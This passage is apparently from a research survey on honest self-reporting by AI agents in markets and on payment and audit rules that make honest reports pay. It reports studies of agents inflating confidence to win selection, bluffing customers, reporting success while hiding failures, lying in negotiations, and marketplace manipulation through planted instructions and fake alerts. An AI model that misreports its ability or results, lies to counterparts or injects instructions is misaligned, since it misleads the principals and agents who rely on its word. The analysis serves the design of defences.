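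| Need: how much of a resource the agent requires | Overstating it, if the resource is free | A meter, after the allocation |
| Reliability: how often the agent succeeds | Overstating it, if the fee doesn't depend on success | Results from many attempts |

An agent's claim about its own reliability is the hardest to check, because a single failure is consistent with a success rate of either 60 or 90 percent. It is also the claim that researchers have tested most.

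### Overconfidence without a reason to lie

Agents can be badly overconfident even when they have nothing to gain from overstating their ability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate. Reviewing the finished work didn't help much. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after review, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs.

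An owner who sees an inflated figure therefore can't conclude that the agent is bidding strategically. To find out whether incentives matter, an experiment has to hold the agent's belief fixed and change only what the agent gains from its report.

### Confidence reports that decide who is selected

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, ran such an experiment on 200 web searches. Six agents (two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) found material for each search and estimated how likely it was to be relevant. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues then froze the material, the supporting evidence and this first estimate, and asked the same model for its confidence again under three conditions. The first was a neutral request. In the second, the agent benefited from being one of the two agents selected. The third added a reward for accuracy,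 based on the squared difference between the report and the outcome. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so on its own it is highest, on average, when the agent reports what it believes.

| Condition | Change in confidence from neutral | Average distance from first figure | Agents that rose above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection benefit | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
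| Selection benefit and accuracy reward | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The last column covers only agents whose first figure was too low for selection. The cutoff must be the original one, because only two of six agents can be selected at once. If all the agents inflate together, most of them gain nothing, and the ranking stops being useful. The accuracy reward reduced the inflation but didn't end it, because a small exaggeration costs little accuracy and can win the whole selection benefit. (Payments that cancel this benefit can make honesty the best choice.)

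The agents had no calculator for comparing payoffs, so the inflation came from the models' own responses to the stated incentive. But the experiment doesn't show that agents would inflate without being told the payoffs. The frozen figure is also only a rough measure of belief, since asking again under neutral conditions changed it by 0.185 on average. None of those changes moved an agent above the cutoff, possibly because most were downward or because the agents started far below it.

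The results also don't show which models are most inclined to inflate. In a separate analysis, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had a program choose the most profitable report for each agent. DeepSeek's first figures were the most accurate, yet the program changed them the most. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence about the model's character, because the size of the most profitable exaggeration depends partly on how far an agent starts from the cutoff. The analysis does show that a well-calibrated agent can still gain from misreporting.

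### Confidence reports to a single customer

A second experiment tells the model its true odds of success, so there is no uncertainty about what it believes. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user either does a task herself, which is costly but certain to succeed, or pays an agent that may fail. The agent reports high or low confidence and earns its fee whenever she delegates. She learns how good it is only from the tasks she gives it.

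The language model acting as the agent reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks where it had information that it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98.3 percent of the tasks it would probably complete.

Arghal and colleagues then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions without stating the odds. Outside the game, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. The game's incentives doubled this gap to 19.2 points. They also made the model's reported confidence less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, reducing the difference in average confidence between the two from 28.5 to 13.9 points. When the model reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 86.8 percent of the time outside the game and 74.0 percent inside it.

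The theory in the same paper explains why concern for reputation only partly restrains an agent from bluffing. If the user believes that the agent always reports honestly, she will blame bad luck when it claims high confidence and fails, so the agent loses nothing by bluffing. An agent that maximizes only its fees will therefore bluff, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

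Arghal and colleagues calculated that, because of this behaviour, a user who takes reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71 percent would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent distorts its reports. If an agent says "high" for both easy and hard tasks, she can trust it less overall, but she can't tell which tasks are hard. The experiment tested one model, with a perfectly rational program as the user and no rival agents. Competition could give agents more reason to exaggerate, or it could let the user switch to another agent.

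### Capacity and need

Few studies directly test whether language models misreport capacity or need. The closest evidence comes from theory, simulations without language models, and related tasks. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) analyses systems that repeatedly reassign scarce resources such as graphics processors. If the system adjusts its internal prices based on past reports, users can inflate or withhold demand now to get better terms later.

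Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated an energy reserve that could reward exaggeration, because in a shortage each household gets the same fraction of its request. Suppose 6 kWh remain and four households each need 2.75 kWh. If all request what they need, each gets 1.5 kWh. If one doubles its request to 5.5 kWh, it gets 2.4 kWh and the others get 1.2 kWh each.

The gain from exaggerating also depends on how scarce the resource is. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) compares a planner who receives true demands with one who wrongly trusts inflated ones. The planner's allocation rule is the best one when agents report honestly. Agents have the most to gain from exaggerating when supply is at an intermediate level, because the rule limits even agents that report high demand when supply is very scarce, and everyone already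 gets what they need when it is plentiful.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language models sometimes misstate their preferences when a matching rule rewards it. But ranking partners is different from reporting how many machine-hours a job needs. A direct test could give each agent a job that needs a known number of machine-hours, and vary only whether the number it reports determines its share.

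### Choosing agents by their own claims

Inflated claims do the most damage when weak agents make them. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. Over 100 tasks, choosing the agent with the highest claim produced an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

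This reversal happened because the agent with the highest claim was worse than the average agent. If an agent of quality 0.85 had claimed 0.99 and won every task, the owner would have missed the best agent but still done better than random. If all ten had overstated their quality by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't have changed. It is plausible that agents overstate by different amounts, though, since one that succeeds 95 percent of the time has much less room to exaggerate than a weak one.

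Prakash varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggeration and the number of agents. Choosing agents by their self-claimed quality did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 configurations, mostly where at least 30 percent of agents were dishonest and their exaggeration was moderate or large. In this simulation, trusting claims was risky but usually still better than ignoring them.

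The check with real models is much weaker evidence. It used ten reasoning tasks and three agents: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. Prakash assigned the restricted Haiku the highest claim, so the test can't show whether agents would inflate their own claims. Choosing agents by their claims scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and always choosing Sonnet, the best model, both scored 9.30. Knowing the true ranking therefore brought no measurable benefit here. Sonnet also judged the answers and may have marked short ones down for their length.

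Even praise that contains no factual claim can sway agents that hire other agents or choose software tools. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool descriptions and had them call one tool from each pair. Adding four kinds of praise, such as "world-class", to a tool's description raised its selection rate by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification helped about as much as a single superlative. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B each used a tool over seven times as often as an identical one after a sentence was added calling it the most effective for its purpose.

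Praise in a tool's description could also make a model more likely to choose the tool despite a stated capacity limit that ruled it out. In one task, an agent had to handle a 300 MB file and could choose a tool limited to 5 MB or one limited to 2 GB. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time when its description had no praise and 80 percent of the time when it did. Across four such applications, praise raised the rate of choosing a tool that could not do the task from 16 to 51 percent. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, so the problem was specific to numerical limits.

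Putting limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49 to 88 percent. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, since the model already chose correctly 84 percent of the time when given plain prose without it. Wang treats the results as provisional until independent raters have checked the wording of the praise, but they suggest that a provider may not need to lie about its capacity if praise can make the buyer overlook its limits.

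### The market for lemons

In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) argues that unverified claims can eventually drive reliable agents out of a market. The economist George Akerlof first made this argument in 1970 about goods whose quality buyers can't observe, such as used cars. Suppose reliable providers succeed 92 percent of the time and unreliable ones 55 percent, as in Mittal's simulation, and callers pay $1 for each percentage point of reliability they expect.

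1. Publishing a claim costs nothing, so both kinds of provider advertise the same skill in the same words.
2. Callers can't tell them apart and pay for the average. If half the providers are reliable, everyone earns $73.50 per job.
3. Being reliable costs extra, say $10 per job for a better model and more testing. A provider that stops spending this saves $10 and still earns $73.50, because one provider barely changes the average.
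4. As more providers stop, the average falls towards 55 percent and the price towards $55. A reliable provider that could earn $80 elsewhere would have left already.

A test can reverse this if it is harder for unreliable providers to pass. Being recognised as reliable is worth $37 here, the difference between $92 and $55. If passing costs a reliable provider $2, it gains $35 by taking the test, which is more than the $10 it spends on being reliable. An unreliable provider won't take the test if faking a pass costs it more than $37.

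The argument assumes that agents can make claims freely and without verification, and current protocols closely match that assumption. Mittal compared Agent2Agent's cards with tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside software. Both describe how to call a service, but neither has a field for its success rate, the evidence behind a claim, or the date of the last check.

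In practice, however, callers usually have more information than the advertisement. They can run a trial, remember earlier results, or recognise the company behind an agent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that benchmark scores and word of mouth already give language models reputations. The assumption that callers have only the advertisement fits best for a new agent from an unknown provider that doesn't disclose its model. The argument also assumes that reliability brings a provider no other benefit, but a company that sells the same model to customers who test it has a reason to keep it reliable.

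Two of the theory's other assumptions fail in ways that could make the market worse. In the theory, callers judge claims rationally and pay every provider a price based on average quality, but Wang's models favoured whichever provider praised itself. Providers in the theory also know their own quality, but Mittal expects many false claims from language models to be sincere. The threat of a penalty doesn't deter a provider that expects to succeed, although a test would still expose its false claims.

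Mittal's simulated market collapses within a few rounds, but he chose the success rates and used no language models. The simulation confirms that the argument follows from its assumptions, but not that any existing directory has collapsed.

### Attested and observed quality

Prakash proposes labelling each quality score with its source: the agent itself, the system that runs the agents and records their results, a third party that vouches for the agent, or an outside benchmark. A caller could then ignore scores that agents gave themselves. Someone would have to do the checking, and Prakash acknowledges that no infrastructure for such attestation exists yet. His simulation used the true quality as the "attested" score, so the 0.95 result is what perfect checking would achieve.

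An attester may be careless or take bribes. Mittal suggests that attesters publish a record of their tests so that others can repeat them, and that callers compare the attester's scores with their own results. This would expose invented results, but not a biased choice of test questions. An attestation can also become outdated if the provider switches to a cheaper model, so it should expire after a set time and whenever the model changes.

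Observed quality relies on past jobs instead, and it can deter false claims if agents want future work. Mittal roughly estimates that an overclaiming provider stands to lose *δpg*/(1 − *δ*), where *g* is the gain per round from passing as reliable, *p* is the chance of detection per round, and *δ* is how much the provider values each round relative to the one before. With *g* = $37 and *δ* = 0.9, a 20 percent chance of detection makes the loss about $67, which outweighs the immediate gain. At 5 percent, the loss is only about $17, less than the gain. A provider that can return under a new name loses nothing. A new agent has no record to show, even if it is good.

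The record has to come from checking the work, not from the agent's report that it has finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of episodes of misaligned behaviour. It also cites experiments in which agents with broken tools or missing files hid the problem and reported success.

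### Correcting the bids

An owner with enough past results can keep asking agents for their confidence and correct the answers. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built such a system for dividing a problem among models. Each model states its confidence in a step, and software converts this into an estimate of its actual chance of success, based on how often similar claims proved right on public benchmarks. If *p* is the corrected chance and *C* is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's bid is

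*p*<sup>*γ*</sup> − *βC*.

The highest bid wins. A larger *β* gives more weight to cost, and a *γ* below 1 reduces the effect of small differences between very confident models. Suppose *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0.1. One model claims a 95 percent chance of success, but similar claims have proved right only 60 percent of the time, so with a cost of 0.5 its bid is 0.55. Another claims 80 percent, which is corrected to 75 percent, and with a cost of 0.2 it wins with a bid of 0.73. The software calculates cost from published prices and speeds, so a model can't misreport it.

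For grok-4-1, the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The table shows percentage scores for a single strong model and for auctions between two models.

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
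| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

When the auction used the models' raw confidence, it did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks, because overconfident models won steps they couldn't solve. Correcting the confidence made the auction better on all five, although the gain on SciCode was tiny. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng attribute that tiny gain to training the correction on competitive programming, which differs from scientific code.

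Some of the other gains are less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, breaking the problem into steps raised the single model's score to 70.0 without any auction. The full system scored 71.9 with feedback from the correct answers and 70.7 without it, so in a deployment without such feedback, the auction would have added less than a point.

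Agora corrects honest overconfidence, and its models earned nothing for winning. An agent that wanted the work could claim a 99 percent chance of success on every task. After enough failures, the software would correct that figure to, say, 60 percent. The corrected figure would be right on average, but the owner could no longer tell which tasks the agent can do. To get that information from an agent that profits from winning, the owner has to change what the agent gains by reporting it.

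## Can payments and audits make honest reports the best choice?

Suppose the owner of the dataset job starts rewarding agents for accurate confidence reports but still gives the job to whichever agent reports the highest chance of success. Agent E believes it will succeed 60 percent of the time, and its only rival reports just under 65 percent. E can report 60 percent and lose the job, or report 65 percent and win it with a slightly lower accuracy reward.

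### Why an accuracy reward is not enough

The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, pays 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that believes its chance is *q* expects a score of

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

The report affects only the last term, so the expected score is highest when *r* = *q*. Exaggerating by *d* lowers the expected score by *d*², or by *ηd*² if the owner multiplies the score by a weight *η*. With a weight of 1, raising the report from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers E's expected score by 0.0025. If getting the job brings a fixed benefit *b*, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever *b* is greater than *ηd*².

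A larger weight doesn't solve the problem. If selection is worth 1, the owner needs a weight above 400 to deter an exaggeration of 0.05, and above 10,000 to deter one of 0.01. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove that for any finite weight, some agents are close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating. In their web-search experiment, selection was worth 1 and the weight was 1, so every exaggeration that secured a place was profitable.

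The owner could keep the selection rule secret or add some randomness to it. Either change makes the benefit of a given exaggeration less certain, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

### Deducting the benefit of selection

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposed a more direct solution. In its example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster gets a kickback if she chooses the hall. Boutilier's rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever he gains from the mayor's decision. The forecaster's total gain is then the score alone, so he does best by reporting what he believes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring.

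The deduction works only if the owner knows the benefit. Boutilier shows that if the owner knows each benefit to within a range of width *δ*, an agent can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting. But even a small gain can make a large exaggeration worthwhile. If selection is worth 1 and the owner deducts 0.99, E still gains 0.01 from being selected, so E profits from any exaggeration of less than 10 percentage points. Some benefits are also hard for an owner to see, such as access to data that the agent's principal can use elsewhere.

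An agent may also refuse to take part if the deduction is larger than its score. To prevent this, the owner may have to add a payment as large as the gap between the agent's best and worst outcomes. The payment makes sense only if the agent's stake in the decision is small compared with the owner's.

### Audited pivot scoring

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues add two more terms to Boutilier's rule to make exaggeration more expensive. Their audited pivot scoring mechanism has four parts:

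1. The owner deducts the benefit of selection, *b*.
2. A selected agent pays the VCG charge, *c*, for the reported value it costs the other agents. If E displaces a rival that reported 0.65, E pays 0.65.
3. A selected agent earns a credit if its work proves correct. The credit is *xy*, where *x* is the value of the agent's place. If *x* is 1, E expects a credit of 0.60.
4. Every agent earns the weighted Brier score, *ηS*.

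Checking all the work would be expensive, so the owner audits each agent with probability *ε*. Agents receive the credit and the score only when audited, and the owner divides both by *ε* to keep the average payment the same. The full payment is

−*b* − *c* + (*z*/*ε*)(*xy* + *ηS*),

where *z* is 1 if the owner audits the agent and 0 otherwise. The chance of an audit can't depend on the report, or agents could influence it.

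The table shows what E can expect to gain or lose by raising its report from 0.60 to 0.65, if selection is worth 1.

| Rule | Benefit of selection | Deduction | Credit minus charge | Change in score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.0025 | +0.9975 |
| Compensated proper scoring | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| Audited pivot scoring | +1 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.0025 | −0.0525 |

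Both rules with a deduction make honesty the best choice, but E loses 21 times as much from this lie under audited pivot scoring. That rule's charge and credit make E's payoff depend on the quality of the selection. If E displaces a better rival, it is charged the difference.

The score is still necessary because many reports can lead to the same selection. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a belief of 0.165 would do equally well reporting anything from 0.01 to 0.36 if there were no score.

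The larger penalty also provides some protection if the owner misjudges the benefit. If the owner deducts 0.95 instead of 1, E would gain 0.0475 by exaggerating under compensated proper scoring but would still lose 0.0025 under audited pivot scoring. If the rival had reported 0.61, however, E would gain by exaggerating under both rules.

### Results with language models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on the same 200 web searches, this time giving the models a calculator. The calculator listed the expected payoff of every permitted report but didn't mark the best one, and the models made the final choice.

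| Measure | Accuracy reward only | Compensated proper scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the agent's first figure | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents that rose above the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Searches with the same selection as under honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports with the highest expected payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Both rules nearly eliminated exaggeration. The simpler one did better on three of the four measures, including how often the owner made the selection that honest reports would have produced. Audited pivot scoring produced slightly more accurate reports, judged against actual outcomes. Fewer of its agents crossed the cutoff, but this difference is small and may be due to chance.

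With only an accuracy reward, 75.3 percent of agents crossed the cutoff when they had the calculator, compared with 51.6 percent in the earlier test without one. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the increase makes sense because a calculator makes it easier to find a profitable lie.

This was an easy test of honesty. Each model saw its own first figure, its rivals' reports and a table in which the honest report had the highest payoff, so it mainly had to find the largest number. The results don't show whether models would work out these payoffs from a description of the rules.

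The case for the more complicated rule, audited pivot scoring, comes from simulations in which a program chose the reports. With exact payoffs, both rules produced perfectly honest reports. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the payoffs, the selection changed in 18.6 percent of cases under compensated proper scoring and 11.2 percent under audited pivot scoring. When they misstated the benefit of selection by 5 percent, the selection still matched the one from honest reports in about 15 percent of cases under compensated proper scoring and 46.5 percent under audited pivot scoring. An owner could get similar protection against calculation errors from the simpler rule by multiplying the score's weight by about eight, but the payments would vary much more.

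Even honest reports don't guarantee a good selection. In another test, the agents discussed their estimates before reporting, which cut their average squared error from 0.414 to 0.198. But the quality of the search results fell from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The revised estimates were closer to the truth on average but worse for telling good sources from bad ones. A payment rule can get agents to report what they believe, but it can't make those beliefs more useful for choosing sources.

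Both rules also require the owner to audit agents that weren't selected. That is possible in a web search, because every agent has already found its documents. But in the dataset job, an agent that isn't selected never does the work, so the owner has nothing to audit.

### Paying for completed work

If only the winner does the work, the owner can base the payment on the result. Suppose a task is worth 40 if completed. Agent A would spend 10 attempting it and succeed 90 percent of the time, for an expected surplus of 0.9 × 40 − 10 = 26. Agent B would spend 5 but succeed only half the time, for an expected surplus of 15, so A should get the task.

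If B claims a 95 percent chance of success, its reported surplus is 33 and it wins. If the VCG payment depended only on the reports, B would receive 0.95 × 40 − 26 = 12 whether or not it succeeded, and would keep 7 after its costs. Every agent would therefore have a reason to claim certain success.

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, replace the reported chance of success in this payment with the actual result. The winner receives the task's full value only if the task succeeds, but always pays the surplus that the other agents could have produced. B would get 40 − 26 = 14 for a success and pay 26 for a failure. After its cost of 5, it would gain 9 half the time and lose 31 the other half, for an average loss of 11.

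If both agents are honest, A wins and pays B's surplus of 15. A receives 25 if it succeeds and pays 15 if it fails. After costs, its average profit is 11. The owner ends up with 15 whether A succeeds or fails, so A's principal bears all the risk.

These penalties can be large. In an example from Porter and colleagues, an honest agent with a 90 percent chance of success makes 40 when it succeeds and loses 170 when it fails, for an average profit of only 19. But the owner can't drop the penalties, because if attempting the task cost nothing and failure had no penalty, every agent would claim certain success.

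The rule becomes harder to apply when tasks depend on one another. Suppose two tasks are worth 40 together and nothing separately, and only one agent can do each. Without either agent the owner gets nothing, so each can claim to have added nearly 40, and the owner may pay almost 80 for something worth 40. Porter and colleagues prove that in such cases no rule can guarantee honest reports, the best allocation, willing participation and no loss for the owner all at once. The same is true when one task can't start until another is finished. Their modified rule for this case makes honesty an agent's best choice only if the other agents are honest too.

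### When success is hard to judge

A task may also partly succeed. In *Task Allocation on Networks with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2022) have agents report the chance of each level of quality, such as 30 percent for good work, 20 percent for poor work and 50 percent for failure. The owner then pays for the quality it actually receives.

The owner and the agent may disagree about what counts as success. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) describes a rendering company that sincerely considers its images good enough for a feature film, while the film company doesn't. The paper suggests combining reports from several agents that have dealt with the rendering company, giving more weight to agents whose standards resemble the buyer's.

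A sincerely overconfident agent would still take the task. If B really believed its chance of success was 95 percent, it would expect a profit of 7 but lose 11 on average. Those losses would at least give its principal a reason to test or replace it.

When nobody can check the outcome, the owner can ask several agents the same question and pay them according to how their answers compare. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for tasks such as labeling images. The system learns how agents' answers are related and gradually reduces the payments needed to keep them honest. However, honesty is an agent's best choice only if the others are honest too. If the agents are copies of one language model, paying them for agreement could also reward a shared mistake.

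### Who bears the penalty

In the experiments with language models, the payoffs existed only as text in a prompt and numbers in a table. No principal lost money when an agent exaggerated. The results therefore show how models respond to described incentives, and agents may behave differently over months of paid work.

An agent pursues money only if its instructions or training lead it to. In a real market, its principal would pay the penalty. The payment rules give the principal a reason to choose a well-calibrated model and tell it to report honestly, but the agent still has to follow those instructions. An agent told only to win as many contracts as possible might ignore the penalties.

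The principal also has to be able to pay. Suppose B's principal can abandon its account after losing a deposit of 3, instead of paying the full penalty of 26. If B falsely claimed a 95 percent chance of success, it would gain 9 if it succeeded and lose 8 if it failed, for an average gain of 0.50. A deposit of 26 would prevent this, but small providers might not be able to afford it.

If all the agents belong to one organisation, payments between them are only bookkeeping. The operator could instead ask each agent for its confidence without mentioning selection, as the neutral request in the web-search experiment did. This may work less well if agents can guess what their answers are for.

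### The cost of rare audits

Auditing less often saves money but makes payments less predictable. With a 10 percent audit rate, an agent owed an average of 1 receives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. In simulations by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, the variance of payments at this rate was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web searches and 30 times as high in a database-repair task. In more than half of the rounds, the owner audited none of the six agents.

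The guarantee of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payment in the current round. But a principal with little cash may care more about avoiding a large loss, so it might leave the market or prefer a dishonest report that makes its income steadier. Agents may also accept a loss in one round to build a reputation that brings them future work. More frequent audits would reduce the problem of principals avoiding large losses, but not the problem of agents building reputations.

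### Agents that coordinate their reports

Proper scoring rules make honesty the best choice for an agent acting alone, but a group can often do better by coordinating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of three forecasters who believe the chance of rain is 40, 50 and 90 percent. If they all report 60 percent instead, their combined Brier score rises by 0.14 whether or not it rains, and they can share the gain. They are also guaranteed a profit if they all report the same number anywhere between 54.6 and 63.7 percent.

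In this example the average forecast is still 60 percent, but the owner can no longer tell that one forecaster is much more confident than the others. If the forecasts estimated each agent's chance of completing a job, the owner would lack the information it needed to choose between them. One principal running all three agents could arrange this without negotiating with anyone.

Any strictly proper scoring rule that pays each expert separately lets experts who disagree profit this way. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) prevents these guaranteed profits by making each expert's payment also depend on the other experts' reports. Colluders could still raise their expected profit. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) addresses this problem with further changes to the payments. These rules concern rewards for forecasts, so an owner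 would still have to deal with the benefit of being selected.

Payment by results is also vulnerable to collusion. If B agrees not to compete for the task worth 40, A no longer has to pay the 15 that B could have produced. A's expected profit rises from 11 to 26, which it can share with B, and the owner's income falls from 15 to zero. A still does the task and has reported its own cost and reliability honestly, so auditing its work would reveal nothing wrong.

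## How do agents deceive, exploit and sabotage one another?

Besides colluding against an owner, an agent can profit at the expense of the agent it is dealing with. Suppose B is again selling A the computing block, which is worth 65 to B's principal and 90 to A's. B may open at 88, keep its own limit secret and walk away from any offer below 80. This is hard but honest bargaining, because B leaves A free to judge each offer by what the block is worth to A's principal.

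Manipulation means changing another agent's bid or agreement through false claims, pressure or planted instructions. B makes a false claim if it invents a rival offer of 85, and applies pressure if it threatens to disrupt A's other jobs. B plants an instruction if its offer contains text that A's model may mistake for an order from A's principal, an attack called prompt injection. A false claim distorts A's view of the deal and a threat makes refusal worse for A, but a planted instruction can stop A from weighing the deal at all.

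If A believes the lie about a rival offer and pays 86 instead of splitting the gain evenly at 77.50, A's principal loses 8.50 to B's principal, and total surplus stays the same. But if A is allowed to spend at most 80, the same lie makes A give up, and both principals lose a deal worth 25.

### Lies in negotiation

In an early experiment, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) found that an agent could raise its payoff by 20 percent against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. Their paper, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, the test platform they used. The researchers chose the tactic, so the result doesn't show that agents would use it on their own.

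In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models lie. Thirteen models negotiated against one another in exercises adapted from business-school courses. In one exercise, they negotiated only the price of clearing storm debris. In others, they had to settle several terms of a job offer or of a licence for a medical compound. Each agent had private instructions stating its payoffs and what it would get if the talks failed. GPT-5 read each transcript alongside these instructions and counted false statements of fact, such as an invented order from a boss or a misstated budget. It didn't count low offers or vague remarks about money being tight.

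The table gives the number of lies per 100 messages.

| Model | All negotiations | Several terms | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 47.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.9 | 30.9 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 19.6 | 28.9 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 22.6 | 13.9 | 39.9 |
| o4-mini-high | 19.7 | 6.4 | 46.8 |
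| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 13.7 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 7.9 | 35.4 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 20.6 |
| Grok 3 mini | 5.8 | 3.1 | 11.7 |

The four Grok models lied least overall. Among the other nine, Google's two models had the lowest and highest rates, so a model's family otherwise doesn't predict well how often it lies. Twelve of the thirteen models lied more when they negotiated only the price. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that a seller with nothing else to trade has to persuade with stories about costs, urgency and outside quotes, which the buyer can't check. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which lied twice as often when there were several terms.

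The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact rates. On a sample of 96 transcripts, the number of lies GPT-5 counted correlated at 0.76 with the average of two human readers' counts, which correlated at 0.64 with each other. Eight language models that judged the full set of transcripts agreed only weakly about what was a lie. The ranking hardly changed when Zhu, Cui and colleagues left out judgements of models by others from the same company. The count also includes bluffs about an agent's own limit, which many human negotiators consider a normal part of negotiating.

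Lying was associated with only a small advantage. In negotiations over several terms, agents that told one more lie per message got about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Gemini 3 Pro told about 0.4 more lies per message than Grok 4 in these negotiations, which would correspond to a gain of just over one percentage point. The lies may not have caused even this gain, because an agent that lies more in a given negotiation may also make tougher demands.

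An agent's manner doesn't reveal how much it lies. GPT-5.2 also rated how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business, using only the transcript. The two models that lied most, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the four best rated, and Grok 3 mini, which lied least, was rated worst. GPT-5.2 was one of the models it rated, but judges' measured bias towards their own family was only about one point out of 100. Like this judge, a counterpart reads the messages but not the other side's instructions, so ratings based on how an agent comes across could reward agents that lie fluently.

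Letting an agent prepare more doesn't reliably make it more honest either. Zhu, Cui and colleagues also ran the negotiations with private notes and a planning step before each message. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 32.9 to 45.7 lies per 100 messages, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 26.8 to 19.1.

### False advertising, planted orders and fast replies

In a market with many sellers, an agent can manipulate buyers before any negotiation starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order satisfies a customer only if it includes every item and amenity the customer asked for.

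To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues rewrote businesses' descriptions in five ways. Three versions were meant to persuade customers' agents with false awards and certificates, invented reviews, or warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The fourth contained a planted instruction to always choose the business. The fifth contained a fake emergency alert with instructions not to contact named rivals, falsely described as closed or under investigation. They report vulnerabilities across the models they tested, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models.

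False claims and planted instructions need different defences. A marketplace can check a claimed award against the list of winners, but a planted instruction may not contain any claim to check. To guard against planted instructions, the marketplace could give customers' agents only structured fields such as prices, menus and opening hours, but the agents would then lose any useful detail in the free text.

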